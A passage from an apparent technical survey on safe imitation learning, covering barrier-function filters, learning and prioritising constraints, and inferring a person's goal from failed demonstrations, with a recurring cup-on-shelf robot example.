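A control barrier function offers a more compact check. It is a function $h(s)$ that is positive in safe situations, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation*, use a version for discrete time steps. In its simplest form, each action must satisfy

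$$h(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\alpha)\,h(s_t), \qquad 0 < \alpha \le 1$$

Let $h$ be the cup's distance from the laptop minus 10 cm, and let $\alpha$ be 0.2. The cup may move up to 2 cm closer in one step when it has 10 cm to spare, but only 0.2 cm closer when it has 1 cm to spare, so it slows down and never reaches the boundary. A function is a valid barrier only if the robot always has an action that meets the condition. For a fast or heavy arm, a function of distance alone may not be valid, and $h$ would have to include speed.

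Of these mechanisms, a filter gives the strongest protection because it covers situations that never came up in training. It also needs the most information while the robot is running: the current state, a model of how actions change it, and a safe set. Cao, Joa and Borrelli (2025), in *A Simple Approach to Constraint-Aware Imitation Learning with Application to Autonomous Racing*, note that most such methods assume full knowledge of the state and scale poorly to complex systems. Applying them directly to camera images remains difficult.

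A filter can also block a bad action but leave the task unfinished. If the policy keeps steering over the laptop, the filter may hold the cup at the laptop's edge indefinitely, because the closest safe action may not lead around it. This is a good reason to train the policy on the constraint as well and keep the filter as a fallback, as Cao and Borrelli recommend.

### Learning the limit from examples of violations

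So far, a program has been able to compute what is safe. The 2025 racing study deals with a case where it can't, and where some of the expert's own runs fail. The method trains a classifier to predict whether the car can still complete the task from a given state. Every state in a successful run counts as safe. States in failed runs count as unsafe, except for those surrounded by nearby safe ones, because a run that ended in a crash may have been fine until the last corner. The training loss adds a penalty of

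$$-\lambda \log \hat p(\text{next state is safe})$$

to ordinary imitation, and a second network predicts the next state.

In the hardest test, the policy drove a simulated car using only a camera image and the car's own speed measurements. It completed 50 laps in a row within 80 rounds of training, while a policy trained the same way without the penalty never completed more than 10. Its average lap took 5.67 seconds, about 18% longer than the expert's 4.81. Results varied a lot during training, and Cao and colleagues stopped it when performance peaked.

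This labeling works in racing because hitting the wall ends the run. A demonstration that crosses the laptop can still end at the top shelf, so all its states would be labeled safe unless someone recorded the demonstration as a failure.

Jang and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDICE*, start from such a judgment. Their learner gets a small set of demonstrations that people have labeled as unwanted and a large unlabeled set that mixes good and bad behavior. The method estimates how often a policy would visit each situation and action if it imitated the unlabeled set without the unwanted part. In its simplest form, the idea is a subtraction:

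$$d_{\text{good}} = \frac{d_{\text{unlabeled}} - \eta\, d_{\text{unwanted}}}{1-\eta}$$

Each $d$ is a distribution over situations and actions, and $\eta$ is the share of unwanted behavior in the unlabeled set. For the six successful deliveries, $\eta$ is one third. Subtracting the crossings leaves the left and right routes with half each. If the estimate of $\eta$ were 0.2, the policy would still cross the laptop in 17% of attempts.

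Jang and colleagues report that SafeDICE satisfied its cost limit without losing reward compared with earlier methods. But the subtraction can only remove kinds of behavior that appear in the unwanted set. If the labeled examples show cups passing over a laptop but none passing over a phone, the subtraction won't remove the behavior of carrying cups over phones. *OSIL* (2026) addresses a related problem, in which the unlabeled attempts break the limit to varying degrees rather than being simply good or bad.

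People may find it easier to demonstrate caution than to label violations. Seo, Shyn and colleagues (2026), in *DexDICE*, combine careful but possibly slow demonstrations with fast but possibly risky ones. Their policy matches the fast demonstrators as closely as it can while using only actions that the careful ones also took in the same situations:

$$\min_\pi\; D(d_\pi \,\|\, d_{\text{fast}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{supp}(d_\pi) \subseteq \text{supp}(d_{\text{careful}})$$

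The support, $\text{supp}$, is the set of situations and actions that occur at all. The constraint therefore restricts what the policy may do but not how often it does it, so a shortcut that one careful demonstrator took once can become the policy's usual route. Requiring the policy to resemble the careful demonstrators overall would make it copy their slowness too.

Seo and colleagues prove that an ideal solution stays out of unsafe regions with high probability, and their method substantially outperformed its competitors on a real mobile robot. The method requires the two sets to overlap. If the careful people never moved quickly, fast movements would lie outside the permitted set even in an empty part of the room.

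### When no policy can obey every limit

Suppose the cup must stay at least 20 cm from both the laptop and the lamp, but the gap between them is only 30 cm and there is no other way through. No policy can deliver the cup and satisfy both rules. Because the violation never reaches zero, a Lagrange multiplier keeps rising, and training can become unstable.

*Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (Andrews, Carpentier and Sathya, 2026) studies this case. The augmented Lagrangian method combines a multiplier with a squared penalty. Earlier work had shown that when convex constraints conflict, the method converges to the closest feasible problem, in which the limits have moved by the smallest amount that makes them compatible. If both rules are treated equally, the cup passes 15 cm from each object and breaks each rule by 5 cm.

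That compromise may be worse than keeping the more important rule. Andrews and colleagues therefore make the penalty for breaking the less important rule negligible relative to the penalty for breaking the other. The resulting policy first obeys the more important rule, then breaks the other as little as possible, and then imitates the demonstrations as closely as those two priorities allow. If the laptop matters more, the cup passes 20 cm from it and 10 cm from the lamp.

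The test used a simulated car that sometimes met a pedestrian with little warning. One rule limited the car's total acceleration, which includes braking, and the other required the car to brake hard enough to stop in time. The demonstrators braked with varying force and did not always stop.

| Driver | Collisions |
|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 18% |
| Acceleration limit only | 31% |
| Both rules, equal priority | 14% |
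| Both rules, pedestrian first | 0% |

Enforcing only the acceleration limit made the car more dangerous than the people it imitated, because the limit prevented the hard braking that had saved pedestrians in the demonstrations. A constraint that is sensible in normal driving can remove the best response to an emergency. The test is a toy example, and the theory assumes that the constraints are convex and that some policy can satisfy the important rule. Neural networks do not generally meet the convexity assumptions, although the result in this test agreed with the theory.

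Driving often involves more than two rules. Veer, Leung and colleagues (2022), in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, rank them in a strict order. When the car ahead brakes suddenly, for example, a car should swerve onto the shoulder, because avoiding a collision ranks above keeping off the shoulder. With $N$ rules, checking every combination of kept and broken ones could require solving $2^N$ planning problems. They use a single reward function instead:

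$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(a^{N-i+1}\,\text{step}(\rho_i) + \frac{\rho_i}{N}\right), \qquad a > 2$$

Here $\rho_i$ measures how comfortably a trajectory satisfies rule $i$, scaled to lie between $-a/2$ and $a/2$, and $\text{step}(\rho_i)$ is 1 if the trajectory satisfies the rule and 0 otherwise. With three rules and $a = 2.01$, satisfying the top rule is worth 8.12, the second 4.04 and the third 2.01. The top rule therefore outweighs the other two together. The second term is too small to reverse that order, so it only ranks trajectories that satisfy the same rules.

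This reward has many local peaks, so the planner first compares a large set of ready-made trajectories and then refines the best one. The planner produced seven to ten plans a second in simulated traffic.

A person still has to choose the order, and a strict order allows no exceptions. If the laptop rule ranks above delivery, the robot will leave the cup on the table rather than pass 1 mm too close to the laptop. If delivery ranks first, it will cross the laptop whenever that is the only route. The demonstrations don't show which order is right, because a safe route was available in all ten.

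### Inferring the limit from the demonstrations

When nobody has stated a constraint, a learner can try to infer one from what the demonstrators avoided. If the reward favors speed but every demonstrator takes a longer path around a laptop, something about the shorter path is probably forbidden. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning searches for the constraints that best explain such choices, given a known reward.

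As with inferred rewards, more than one rule usually fits the demonstrations. The rule might protect the laptop, the papers next to it or that whole side of the table. The inference also assumes that the demonstrators obeyed the rule. If two of six successful demonstrations included a crossing, the learner would conclude that crossing is permitted, so the riskiest demonstrations have the most influence on the rule it infers.

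*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) presents SafeQIL, a method that doesn't name the constraint. It trains a discriminator to estimate the probability $\phi(s)$ that a situation $s$ resembles the demonstrations. The learner gets more of the ordinary task reward in more familiar situations, and a penalty of $\log \phi(s)$ in unfamiliar ones, which is −0.7 at a probability of 50% and −3.0 at 5%. SafeQIL also limits the estimated value of an unfamiliar situation by comparing it with a demonstrated one, so that a large expected reward doesn't lead the learner away from demonstrated situations.

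SafeQIL was tested on four simulated tasks, with 40 human demonstrations for each. The table compares it with ordinary reinforcement learning and with VICRL, a method that infers an explicit constraint. Each cell gives the safety cost, where lower is better, followed by the task reward.

| Task | No constraint | VICRL | SafeQIL | Human demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal among hazards | 49 / 27.5 | 63 / 21.9 | 34 / 5.3 | 0 / 11.4 |
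| Circle within boundaries | 392 / 58.8 | 5 / 26.3 | 29 / 27.1 | 0 / 24.3 |
| Press buttons | 299 / 19.5 | 35 / −14.1 | 70 / −3.8 | 0 / 14.1 |
| Push an object | 245 / 1.5 | 56 / −9.1 | 57 / −0.6 | 0 / 7.5 |

SafeQIL cut the cost by 30% to 92% compared with unconstrained learning, but the human demonstrators had zero cost in all four tasks and a higher reward than SafeQIL in three. SafeQIL therefore learned policies that broke the rules even though the demonstrations never did, and it largely failed at the button and pushing tasks. The results also varied between training runs, especially for the buttons. If risky demonstrations passed above the laptop, SafeQIL would reward those situations like any other part of the route, because they appear in the demonstrations.

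Vishwakarma and colleagues learn a barrier function on a similar assumption, treating everything the expert did as safe and everything the learner does in training as unsafe. On a real wheeled robot, two policies trained with the barrier had no collisions in 20 trials each, while the same policies without it collided in 6 and 10 trials. One of the policies with the barrier reached the goal in 13 trials, but the other did so in only one. They acknowledge that the barrier can become too cautious when the demonstrations cover few of the valid strategies. For example, if everyone had passed the lamp on the left, the barrier might treat the right-hand route as unsafe.

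They also suggest, without testing it, a way to combine a learned limit with a stated one:

$$h(s) = \min\left(h_{\text{stated}}(s),\; h_{\text{learned}}(s)\right)$$

A situation then counts as safe only if both functions are positive. The two laptop crossings could no longer override the stated constraint, and the learner could still infer the unstated rule about the lamp from how people steered around it.

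## Inferring what a failed demonstrator was trying to do

An observer can infer a goal from several attempts even when none of them reached it. Suppose a person lifts a cup toward a marked spot on the top shelf three times, and it lands left of the spot, then right of it, then just short. An observer would probably conclude that the person was aiming for the spot, because a single target explains all three misses. Hindsight relabeling would instead treat each landing place as the goal of that attempt.

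### Toddlers and failed attempts

Children seem to infer what someone was trying to do before they can explain the inference. In *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, Meltzoff (1995) tested forty 18-month-olds, in four groups of ten, with five unfamiliar toys. Each toy had a target act, such as draping a loop over a prong or pulling a dumbbell into two halves. One group watched an adult perform the acts. A second watched the adult fail three times with each toy, each time in a different way. The loop, for example, fell to the left of the prong, then to the right, then below it. A third group saw the adult handle the toys without attempting the acts, and a fourth saw no demonstration. The adult never showed disappointment or described the task.

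Each child then had 20 seconds with each toy. Children who had seen only failures produced the target act in 40 of 50 trials, and those who had seen it completed did so in 38. The other two groups produced it in 10 and 12 trials. The children who saw only failures could have copied the failed movements instead, since nine of the ten children in the third group copied at least one of the adult's arbitrary movements.

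In a second experiment, 60 children saw either a person's hand or a mechanical pincer slip off the end of the dumbbell. Afterwards, 60% of those who had watched the person pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 10% of those who had watched the pincer. Meltzoff concluded that 18-month-olds understand people's behavior in terms of goals. The experiments did not establish whether the children also attributed an intention to the adult's mind.

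Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002), in *Infants' Behavioral Reenactment of "Failed Attempts"*, objected that children may work out what to do from the toys themselves. A child who sees a loop close to a prong may hang it there, whatever the adult intended. They repeated the test with two new conditions. In one, the children saw each toy before and after the act, but a screen hid the act itself. In the other, the adult held the two parts about a centimeter apart for ten seconds, then put them back. The table shows how often the children produced the target act within 20 seconds, with ten children in each group.

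| What the children saw | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Completed act | 76% | 70% |
| Failed attempts | 54% | 44% |
| Before and after only | 48% | 39% |
| Parts held close together | not tested | 48% |
| Unrelated handling | 25% | not tested |

Failed attempts were no more effective than the new conditions. When the researchers counted only each child's first action, failed attempts also did worse than the completed act, at 32% against 60% in the first experiment and 24% against 62% in the second. Huang and colleagues suggest that many children worked out the act while handling the toy. Huang and Charman (2005) found further support for this explanation using videos that emphasized how the objects moved.

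These results weaken Meltzoff's conclusion but do not refute it. With ten children per group, a real difference could easily go unnoticed. The before-and-after condition also showed children the intended result, and an adult who holds a loop in front of a prong may seem about to hang it there. The objection also doesn't easily explain the result with the mechanical pincer, which moved the same toy in much the same way. *Preschoolers' behavioural reenactment of "failed attempts"* (Huang, Heyes and Charman, 2006) found a similar pattern of target acts in children aged about two and a half to three and a half. Other tests have found that children of this age can read intentions, so the toy test alone can't show whether a child is doing so.

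The same ambiguity arises for a robot. It might guess that a cup belongs on a shelf because cups usually do, but it would make the same guess for any demonstrator. To learn what this demonstrator wanted, the robot has to consider how much the attempt changes its guess.

### Why a bad plan does not look like random slips

Bayes' rule can make this comparison if the robot has a model of how someone with each possible goal would behave. The noisily rational model described earlier provides one when applied to single actions:

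$$P(a \mid s, g) \propto \exp\left(\alpha\, Q_g(s,a)\right)$$

Here $Q_g(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and then acting well toward goal $g$, and $\alpha$ measures reliability. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) still uses a version of this formula based on the estimated cost of the best plan after each action.

The model treats each error as a separate slip. Suppose a robot arm can reach the top shelf only if someone raises its base before it picks up the cup. A person who forgets to raise the base picks up the cup, takes ten steps toward the shelf and gets stuck below it. If each wrong step has a 10% chance, the model gives this sequence a probability of one in ten billion for someone who wants the top shelf. But the person made only one mistake and then carried out the plan faithfully, so if 5% of people forget the base, the probability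 is about 5%.

### Sequential Inverse Plan Search

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, therefore put the errors into the planning. Their model of a person searches through possible future situations until a limited budget runs out, carries out the partial plan it has found, and then plans again. The budget is random, with an average of 38 situations in their main tests. The search chooses which situation $s$ to explore next with probability

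$$P(s) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{c(s) + h(s,g)}{\gamma}\right)$$

where $c(s)$ is the cost of getting to $s$, $h(s,g)$ is a rough estimate of the remaining distance to the goal, and $\gamma$ controls randomness. The rough estimate can produce consistent mistakes. If it ignores the limits of the arm, the planner will often move the cup toward the top shelf without raising the base.

Their algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), runs this model for many possible goals and checks which simulations match the observed behavior:

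1. It proposes goals by creating a set of hypotheses, typically ten for each possible goal, with equal weights.
2. It simulates a partial plan for each hypothesis. It plans further only when the current plan runs out or the situation differs from what the plan expected.
3. It compares the situation each hypothesis predicts with the observed one, and multiplies the hypothesis's weight by the probability of that observation.
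4. It adds up the weights for each goal and divides by the total, which gives the probability of that goal. If a few hypotheses have most of the weight, it copies those and drops weak ones.

Suppose the cup rises past the middle shelf. If six of the ten top-shelf plans include this movement and only one of the ten middle-shelf plans does, the probability that the top shelf is the goal is now about 86%. If the demonstrator then gets stuck, this probability doesn't fall much as long as some of the top-shelf plans lead to the same dead end.

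With the grid-world settings, a hypothesis whose prediction is off by one square has its weight divided by about 3,000. All the original hypotheses may therefore fail when someone makes an unusual mistake. For such cases, the algorithm can also propose a goal near the current situation, or replan from around the point where a hypothesis went wrong. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues found these extra proposals necessary for badly flawed and failed plans.

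#### Comparison with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

The researchers mainly compared their method with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which computes the noisily rational behavior for every goal in advance. This takes a lot of computation when there are many possible situations, so they also gave one version the situations in the test data in advance. That version could not be used on new behavior as it happens, but it let them judge the quality of the model separately from how much computation it needs.

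The four test domains were a taxi carrying a passenger, a maze with gems behind locked doors, lettered blocks that spell words, and attacks on computer servers. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after seeing three quarters of an attempt.

| Domain | Possible goals | SIPS | Bayesian method | Bayesian method with advance knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 67% | 92% | 86% |
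| Gem maze | 3 | 74% | 33% | 80% |
| Block words | 5 | 91% | 56% | 96% |
| Server attacks | 20 | 87% | 5% | 100% |

In the maze and the server task, the ordinary Bayesian method did no better than chance because its computation had not converged. It also averaged 154 seconds per observed step in the maze, compared with 0.9 seconds for SIPS. But when given advance knowledge, it ranked the true goal first more often than SIPS in every domain, so the table is evidence that SIPS is practical, but not that it models people better. SIPS gave the true goal a higher probability in the last three domains.

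Most of these domains don't allow irreversible failure, so the advantage of modeling bad plans shows up mainly in selected examples from the maze. In one, a blue gem is behind two locked doors, and the agent needs two more keys but ignores them and uses its only key on the first door. SIPS identifies the blue gem as the most likely goal when the agent turns toward that door, and still does after the agent is stuck. The Bayesian method with advance knowledge favors a red gem that the agent has already passed, then stops updating because no gem is reachable.

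A small pilot group of people also judged ten maze attempts, six of which were inefficient or failed. Their average judgments correlated at 0.89 with SIPS and 0.51 with the Bayesian method. When five people controlled the agent, SIPS ranked their goal first 79% of the time in the maze and 73% with the blocks. The researchers recorded the actions once a person had reached the goal, so this second test is probably weak evidence about failures.

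SIPS also needs a list of possible goals and a symbolic description of how actions change the world. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) relaxes the need for a list of goals in robotics. It represents a person's intent as a short program that can include subgoals, their order and constraints. It infers this program from a few demonstrations by working backward through a planner with limited rationality.

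### Mistakes of goal, plan and action

The dropped cup suggests a slip, whereas a delivery to the middle shelf might come from a bad plan or from confusing the two shelves. Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, extend the planning model to cover all three:

- In a goal mistake, the person temporarily pursues something similar to the intended goal. At each step there is a small probability of confusing the goal or, if it is already confused, of returning to the original.
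- In a plan mistake, the person doesn't look far enough ahead, as in SIPS.
- In an action mistake, the person does something other than the planned action, again with a small probability at each step.

People watched animations of an agent in the gem maze or stacking blocks, and judged at intervals which goal was most likely. After exclusions, 18 people judged the maze and 27 judged the blocks. In one animation, the agent intended to spell "pear" but stacked "paer". Both people and the full model favored "pear" as soon as the four letters were in place. The noisily rational model gave more weight to "reap", because it takes fewer moves to reach from "paer".

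Across all the animations, the correlation between the full model's probabilities and people's judgments was 0.87 in the maze and 0.86 with the blocks, the highest of the models tested. The researchers fitted each model's settings to these same judgments, but the full model kept its advantage under most other settings.

The full model didn't always do best. In the maze, models that accounted only for action mistakes did slightly better on animations that showed action mistakes. With the blocks, simpler models slightly outperformed the full one on both planning and action mistakes. Alanqary and colleagues suggest that the planning mistakes with the blocks took only one or two moves to correct, so random slips explained them well enough. A more complex model is therefore most useful for long or irreversible mistakes, and for confused goals.

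People could also infer the goal without diagnosing the mistake. When asked afterwards, they noticed 81% of the mistakes in the maze and 70% of those with the blocks, but correctly identified action mistakes only 20% of the time. A robot may likewise estimate what someone wanted more reliably than it can explain what went wrong.

### Checking the stated goal against the attempt

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a machine should not treat a person's failure to reach a goal as evidence that they never wanted it. When the person has stated a goal, the machine can compare it with a second estimate, the intention it infers from the failed demonstration.

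Two attempts to shelve a cup can both end on the middle shelf but support opposite conclusions about which shelf the person wanted. Suppose the middle and top shelves are equally likely goals beforehand, and 90% of people who want the middle shelf would move the cup straight there, compared with 5% of those who want the top one. A direct delivery then gives the middle shelf a probability of 95%, which conflicts with an instruction to use the top shelf. In another attempt, the cup rises past the middle shelf, stops just below the top one and comes back down to the middle. If 10% of people who want the top shelf would do this, compared with 1% of those who want the middle one, the top shelf has a probability of 91%, so this attempt supports the instruction despite failing.

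This check is independent only if the inference doesn't start by assuming that the instruction is right. If the robot starts with a 95% probability for the top shelf because the instruction named it, that shelf still has a 51% probability after the direct delivery. This may be a reasonable estimate of what the person wanted, but it obscures how strongly the movement conflicts with the instruction.

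The result also depends on the robot's model of the task. Three independent direct deliveries would favor the middle shelf by nearly 6,000 to 1. But if the arm can't reach the top shelf and the people knew this, those who wanted the top one would probably go straight to the middle as well, and the deliveries would be almost no evidence of their preference. Alanqary and colleagues assume that the observer and the person acting share the same model of the world, which rules out this kind of mismatch.

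Even if the robot correctly infers that someone was aiming for the middle shelf, it can't tell whether the instruction or the person was mistaken.

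## Deciding whether the goal or the demonstration is at fault

A conflict between a stated goal and a demonstration has at least three possible explanations. The demonstrator may have made a mistake. The goal may be wrong, as when someone asks for the top shelf without knowing that it is loose. Or the goal may be right but incomplete, because the person also cares about something they did not mention. The recordings can offer clues about which explanation applies:

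| Explanation | What the recordings tend to contain | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| The demonstrator erred | Misses that vary, or that people try to undo | Give those demonstrations less weight |
| The goal is wrong | The same other outcome each time, which people leave as it is | Replace the goal |
| The goal is incomplete | Attempts that reach the goal but take trouble to avoid something it doesn't mention | Keep the goal and add the missing part |

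These clues can mislead. Three people who misheard the instruction in the same way would also leave their cups on the same wrong shelf.

### Weighing three cups on the middle shelf

Suppose that, before seeing any demonstrations, the robot considers the top shelf nine times as likely as the middle one to be what people want, because the instruction named it. Suppose also that a demonstrator gets the cup to the intended shelf with probability 0.7, puts it on the other shelf with probability 0.2, and otherwise drops it. A middle-shelf ending is then 3.5 times as likely if the middle shelf is the real goal. After three of them,

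$$\frac{P(\text{middle})}{P(\text{top})} = \frac{1}{9}\times\left(\frac{0.7}{0.2}\right)^3 \approx 4.8$$

so the middle shelf is 83% likely, despite the instruction.

This assumes the three endings are independent. If they share one cause, such as a misprinted label that all three people read, they should count only once. The odds are then 3.5 to 9, and the top shelf is still 72% likely. The result would be the same if only one cup had ended on the middle shelf and the other two had landed in places equally likely under either goal. Misses are strong evidence of a different goal only if they are consistent and independent.

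Neither figure includes the six cups that reached the top shelf. Including them makes the odds $9 \times 3.5^6 / 3.5^3$, or about 386 to 1, in favor of the stated goal. The dropped cup doesn't change the odds, because a drop is equally likely under either goal. A robot that looked only at the surprising recordings would reach the opposite conclusion from one that looked at all of them.

The assumed error rate matters just as much:

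| Chance of reaching the intended shelf / the other shelf | Middle shelf, after three independent endings there | Middle shelf, if those endings count once | Odds for the top shelf, with all nine endings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 / 0.40 | 18% | 12% | 18 to 1 |
| 0.70 / 0.20 | 83% | 28% | 386 to 1 |
| 0.85 / 0.05 | 99.8% | 65% | about 44,000 to 1 |

The last column also assumes that every demonstrator knew what was wanted. People who are told to use the top shelf may do so even if the instruction is a mistake. Suppose that when the top shelf is loose, only a third of demonstrators know it and the rest follow the instruction. The probability of a top-shelf ending is then 53% even if the goal is wrong. With the middle row's error rates, the odds for the top shelf after six demonstrations drop from 386 to 1 to about 7.5 to 1, slightly below what they were before any demonstrations.

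These calculations use only where each cup ended up. A method that also uses the path, such as Sequential Inverse Plan Search, would get more information from each attempt.

### Treating the stated goal as evidence

The starting odds of 9 to 1 were a guess about how much an instruction reveals. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, offer a way to work this out for a stated reward function. They treat it as evidence about what the designer wants, and they interpret it in light of the situations the designer had in mind when writing it:

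$$P(\tilde r \mid r^*) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[R^*(\tau) \mid \tau \sim \pi_{\tilde r}\right]\right)$$

Here $\tilde r$ is the stated reward, $r^*$ is the true one, and $\pi_{\tilde r}$ is the behavior that results from optimizing the stated reward in the designer's test environment. $R^*$ is the return of that behavior under the true reward, and $\beta$ measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. The designer is therefore more likely to write a reward that leads to good behavior in the tests. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward.

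Suppose a designer writes a reward of 1 for delivering a cup, with no mention of laptops. The true reward may be the same, or it may also subtract 1 for crossing a laptop. The two are equally likely beforehand, and the designer could have written either. If the test kitchen had no laptop, both rewards would have produced the same behavior there, so the probability that laptops matter stays at 50%. If a laptop lay on the shortest route, a designer who cared about laptops would have seen the robot cross it. With $\beta = 3$, such a designer would write the reward without laptops only 5% of the time, so the probability that laptops matter falls to 9%.

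The same reasoning applies to the loose shelf. If someone wrote the instruction for a kitchen with a solid top shelf, it is little evidence of what they would want in this one.

The exact calculation takes a lot of computation because it requires planning with every reward the designer could have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore also use an approximation in which the robot predicts its own behavior in the test environment, pretends that it has received $\beta$ demonstrations of that behavior, and runs inverse reinforcement learning on them. This puts a stated goal and a set of demonstrations on the same scale. In the shelf example, odds of 9 to 1 are equivalent to about 1.8 demonstrations, so two independent demonstrations that end at the middle shelf would outweigh the instruction.

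They tested the method in a simulated grid world where a robot had to reach a target, preferably over dirt rather than grass. The designer's test map had no lava, but 5% of the new map was lava. The robot sampled rewards that remained plausible and chose a route that would be acceptable under even the worst of them. When the robot had a direct indicator for each type of terrain, it reliably avoided the lava, whereas a robot that took the stated reward literally did not. Results were worse when the robot first had to classify the terrain, because its classifier had not been trained on lava and sometimes labeled it as the target.

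This caution has a cost. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. Their model of the designer also assumes independent errors, so it has the same weakness as the first shelf calculation. A designer who wrongly believes that the top shelf is solid will make the same mistake in every version of the reward. (Multitask Inverse Reward Design, an extension for two conflicting rewards, appears in the next section.)

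### Finding what the goal leaves out

Inverse reward design can reveal that a goal may be incomplete but not what is missing, which demonstrations can help identify. In a blog post, *Goal completion*, Stuart Armstrong imagines an AI that pilots a rocket to a space station. It can change its speed by up to 3 units per turn, and its stated reward is −1 for every turn until it docks. It knows that a change of 3 kills the passenger, but not that this carries a penalty or that a change of 2 is uncomfortable. It also has recordings of human pilots, who never change speed by more than 1.

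The AI can notice that the humans are slower than they would be if they followed only the stated reward. Since a change of 3 leads to a state in which the passenger is dead, that state probably carries a penalty. A change of 2 leads to no special state, so the action itself must carry a penalty.

The size of that penalty is much harder to infer. In a version from a second *Goal completion* post, the humans dock in 12 turns, although a pilot could dock in 9 by using eight changes of 2. Ignoring discounting, the humans' choice implies that the penalty for each such change is at least three eighths of a turn. The true penalty in the example is ten turns.

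Armstrong suggests that the AI look for the missing feature that best separates what the humans did from what would best achieve the stated goal. The AI needs a short list of plausible candidates, because an invented feature such as "does exactly what the humans did" can always fit the recordings perfectly. It could then ask a person whether the best candidate matters. For the cup robot, distance from the lamp would be a candidate because of the detours around it.

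A commenter on the first post raised a good objection. If human pilots spend ten turns on a paper checklist before moving, the AI might conclude that waiting is valuable and copy it. A limitation that all the demonstrators share looks just like an unstated rule.

In *Goal completion: noise, errors, bias, prejudice, preference and complexity*, Armstrong proposes some ways to distinguish mistakes from preferences:

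- Someone who chooses the wrong action by mistake will usually try to undo it.
- Someone with a mistaken plan will keep following it until it visibly fails, then make hurried corrections. When the plan happens to work, the corrections disappear.
- Someone acting on a preference has nothing to correct.

A person who puts the cup on the middle shelf and immediately picks it up again has probably made a mistake. If they walk away, they either wanted it there or don't know it's in the wrong place. Armstrong acknowledges that these distinctions are blurry, especially with few recordings, so a robot should record what people do after an attempt as well as the attempt.

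### Why behavior alone cannot settle the question

All these methods assume something about how people make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that some such assumption is unavoidable. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns any reward into behavior and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy:

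$$\pi = p(R)$$

For any policy and any reward, some planner connects the two. Suppose a person always puts cups on the middle shelf. At least three simple descriptions fit:

- The person wants exactly what they do and is perfectly rational.
- The person wants the opposite and always chooses the worst action.
- The person wants nothing and would behave this way whatever the reward.

More recordings can't rule any of these out, because all three predict the same behavior in every situation. This differs from the ordinary ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning, where watching a perfectly rational person in enough different environments can narrow down the reward.

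Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't settle which reward is correct. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a planner and a reward. The three descriptions above are close to the minimum length because each requires little more than a description of the behavior. Reversing both the planner and the reward of any realistic description also adds almost nothing to its length, so simplicity can't distinguish a reward from its negative.

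They also conjecture that the realistic description is much longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify every human bias. This is less certain, since they support it with qualitative arguments and not a proof. A person's behavior is so complicated that a good account of their goals and biases might be one of the shortest ways to describe it, though even then it would only tie with the degenerate ones.

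The shelf calculation depends on this kind of assumption. If the demonstrators reached the intended shelf with probability 0.2 and the other one with probability 0.7, the same nine endings would make the middle shelf 83% likely instead of giving odds of 386 to 1 against it. The recordings don't exclude that possibility, though few people would take it seriously. Armstrong and Mindermann call the assumptions that exclude such possibilities "normative assumptions" and argue that people must share some of them, because people often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

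A stated goal has the same problem, since writing an instruction is also behavior. Stating the goal helps only if people usually ask for something close to what they want, which is the assumption behind inverse reward design.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) examines what an observer can infer from a demonstrator who is still learning the task, under different assumptions about how that person behaves. If the observer assumes only that the person's average losses shrink toward zero, it can infer the preferred action in each situation but nothing general about how the other actions compare. If the person is noisily rational, the paper proves limits on the error in the inferred reward, and these limits depend on how often the person visits each situation.

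*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that changing the environment can also help. In the cup example, someone could tighten the screws on the top shelf, tell the demonstrators, and record three more deliveries. If the demonstrators now put the cups on the top shelf, they probably avoided it earlier because it was loose. This still requires the modest assumption that people respond sensibly to the repair.

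### Asking about what varied between demonstrations

Asking the person is often easier than running an experiment, but the robot has to know what to ask about. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) looks for clues in how consistent the demonstrations are, because people tend to handle something consistently when they care about it and attend to it. In the paper's example, a robot arm carries a coffee cup across a table. If the cup is always upright but its distance from a laptop varies widely, the person either doesn't care about the laptop or was too busy keeping the cup level to think about it.

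They express this by giving each feature its own reliability:

$$P(\tau) \propto \exp\left(\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\tau)\right)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is a feature such as distance from the laptop, $\theta_i$ is how much the person cares about it, and $\beta_i$ is how carefully they attended to it. Only the product of $\theta_i$ and $\beta_i$ appears, so if it is zero, we can't tell from the demonstrations whether the person was indifferent or distracted. This is a small instance of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem.

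The method compares each feature's variance with the variances from simulated demonstrators who attend to that feature and from those who ignore it. It then names the neglected feature, for example by reporting uncertainty about how to handle distance to the laptop, and asks the person for new demonstrations. When learning the reward, it weights the new demonstrations more heavily for that feature and the old ones more heavily for the rest. A language model removes irrelevant features beforehand. In simulation, the method generally recovered the reward faster than asking about random features.

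Merker and colleagues also tested the questions with 12 people and a real robot arm. The researchers told everyone all four objectives, and the robot always correctly named the underspecified feature. Explanations improved the learned reward by 0.021 on a normalized scale. Asking for more demonstrations without guidance lowered it by 0.018, and first letting people watch the robot's current behavior lowered it by 0.016.

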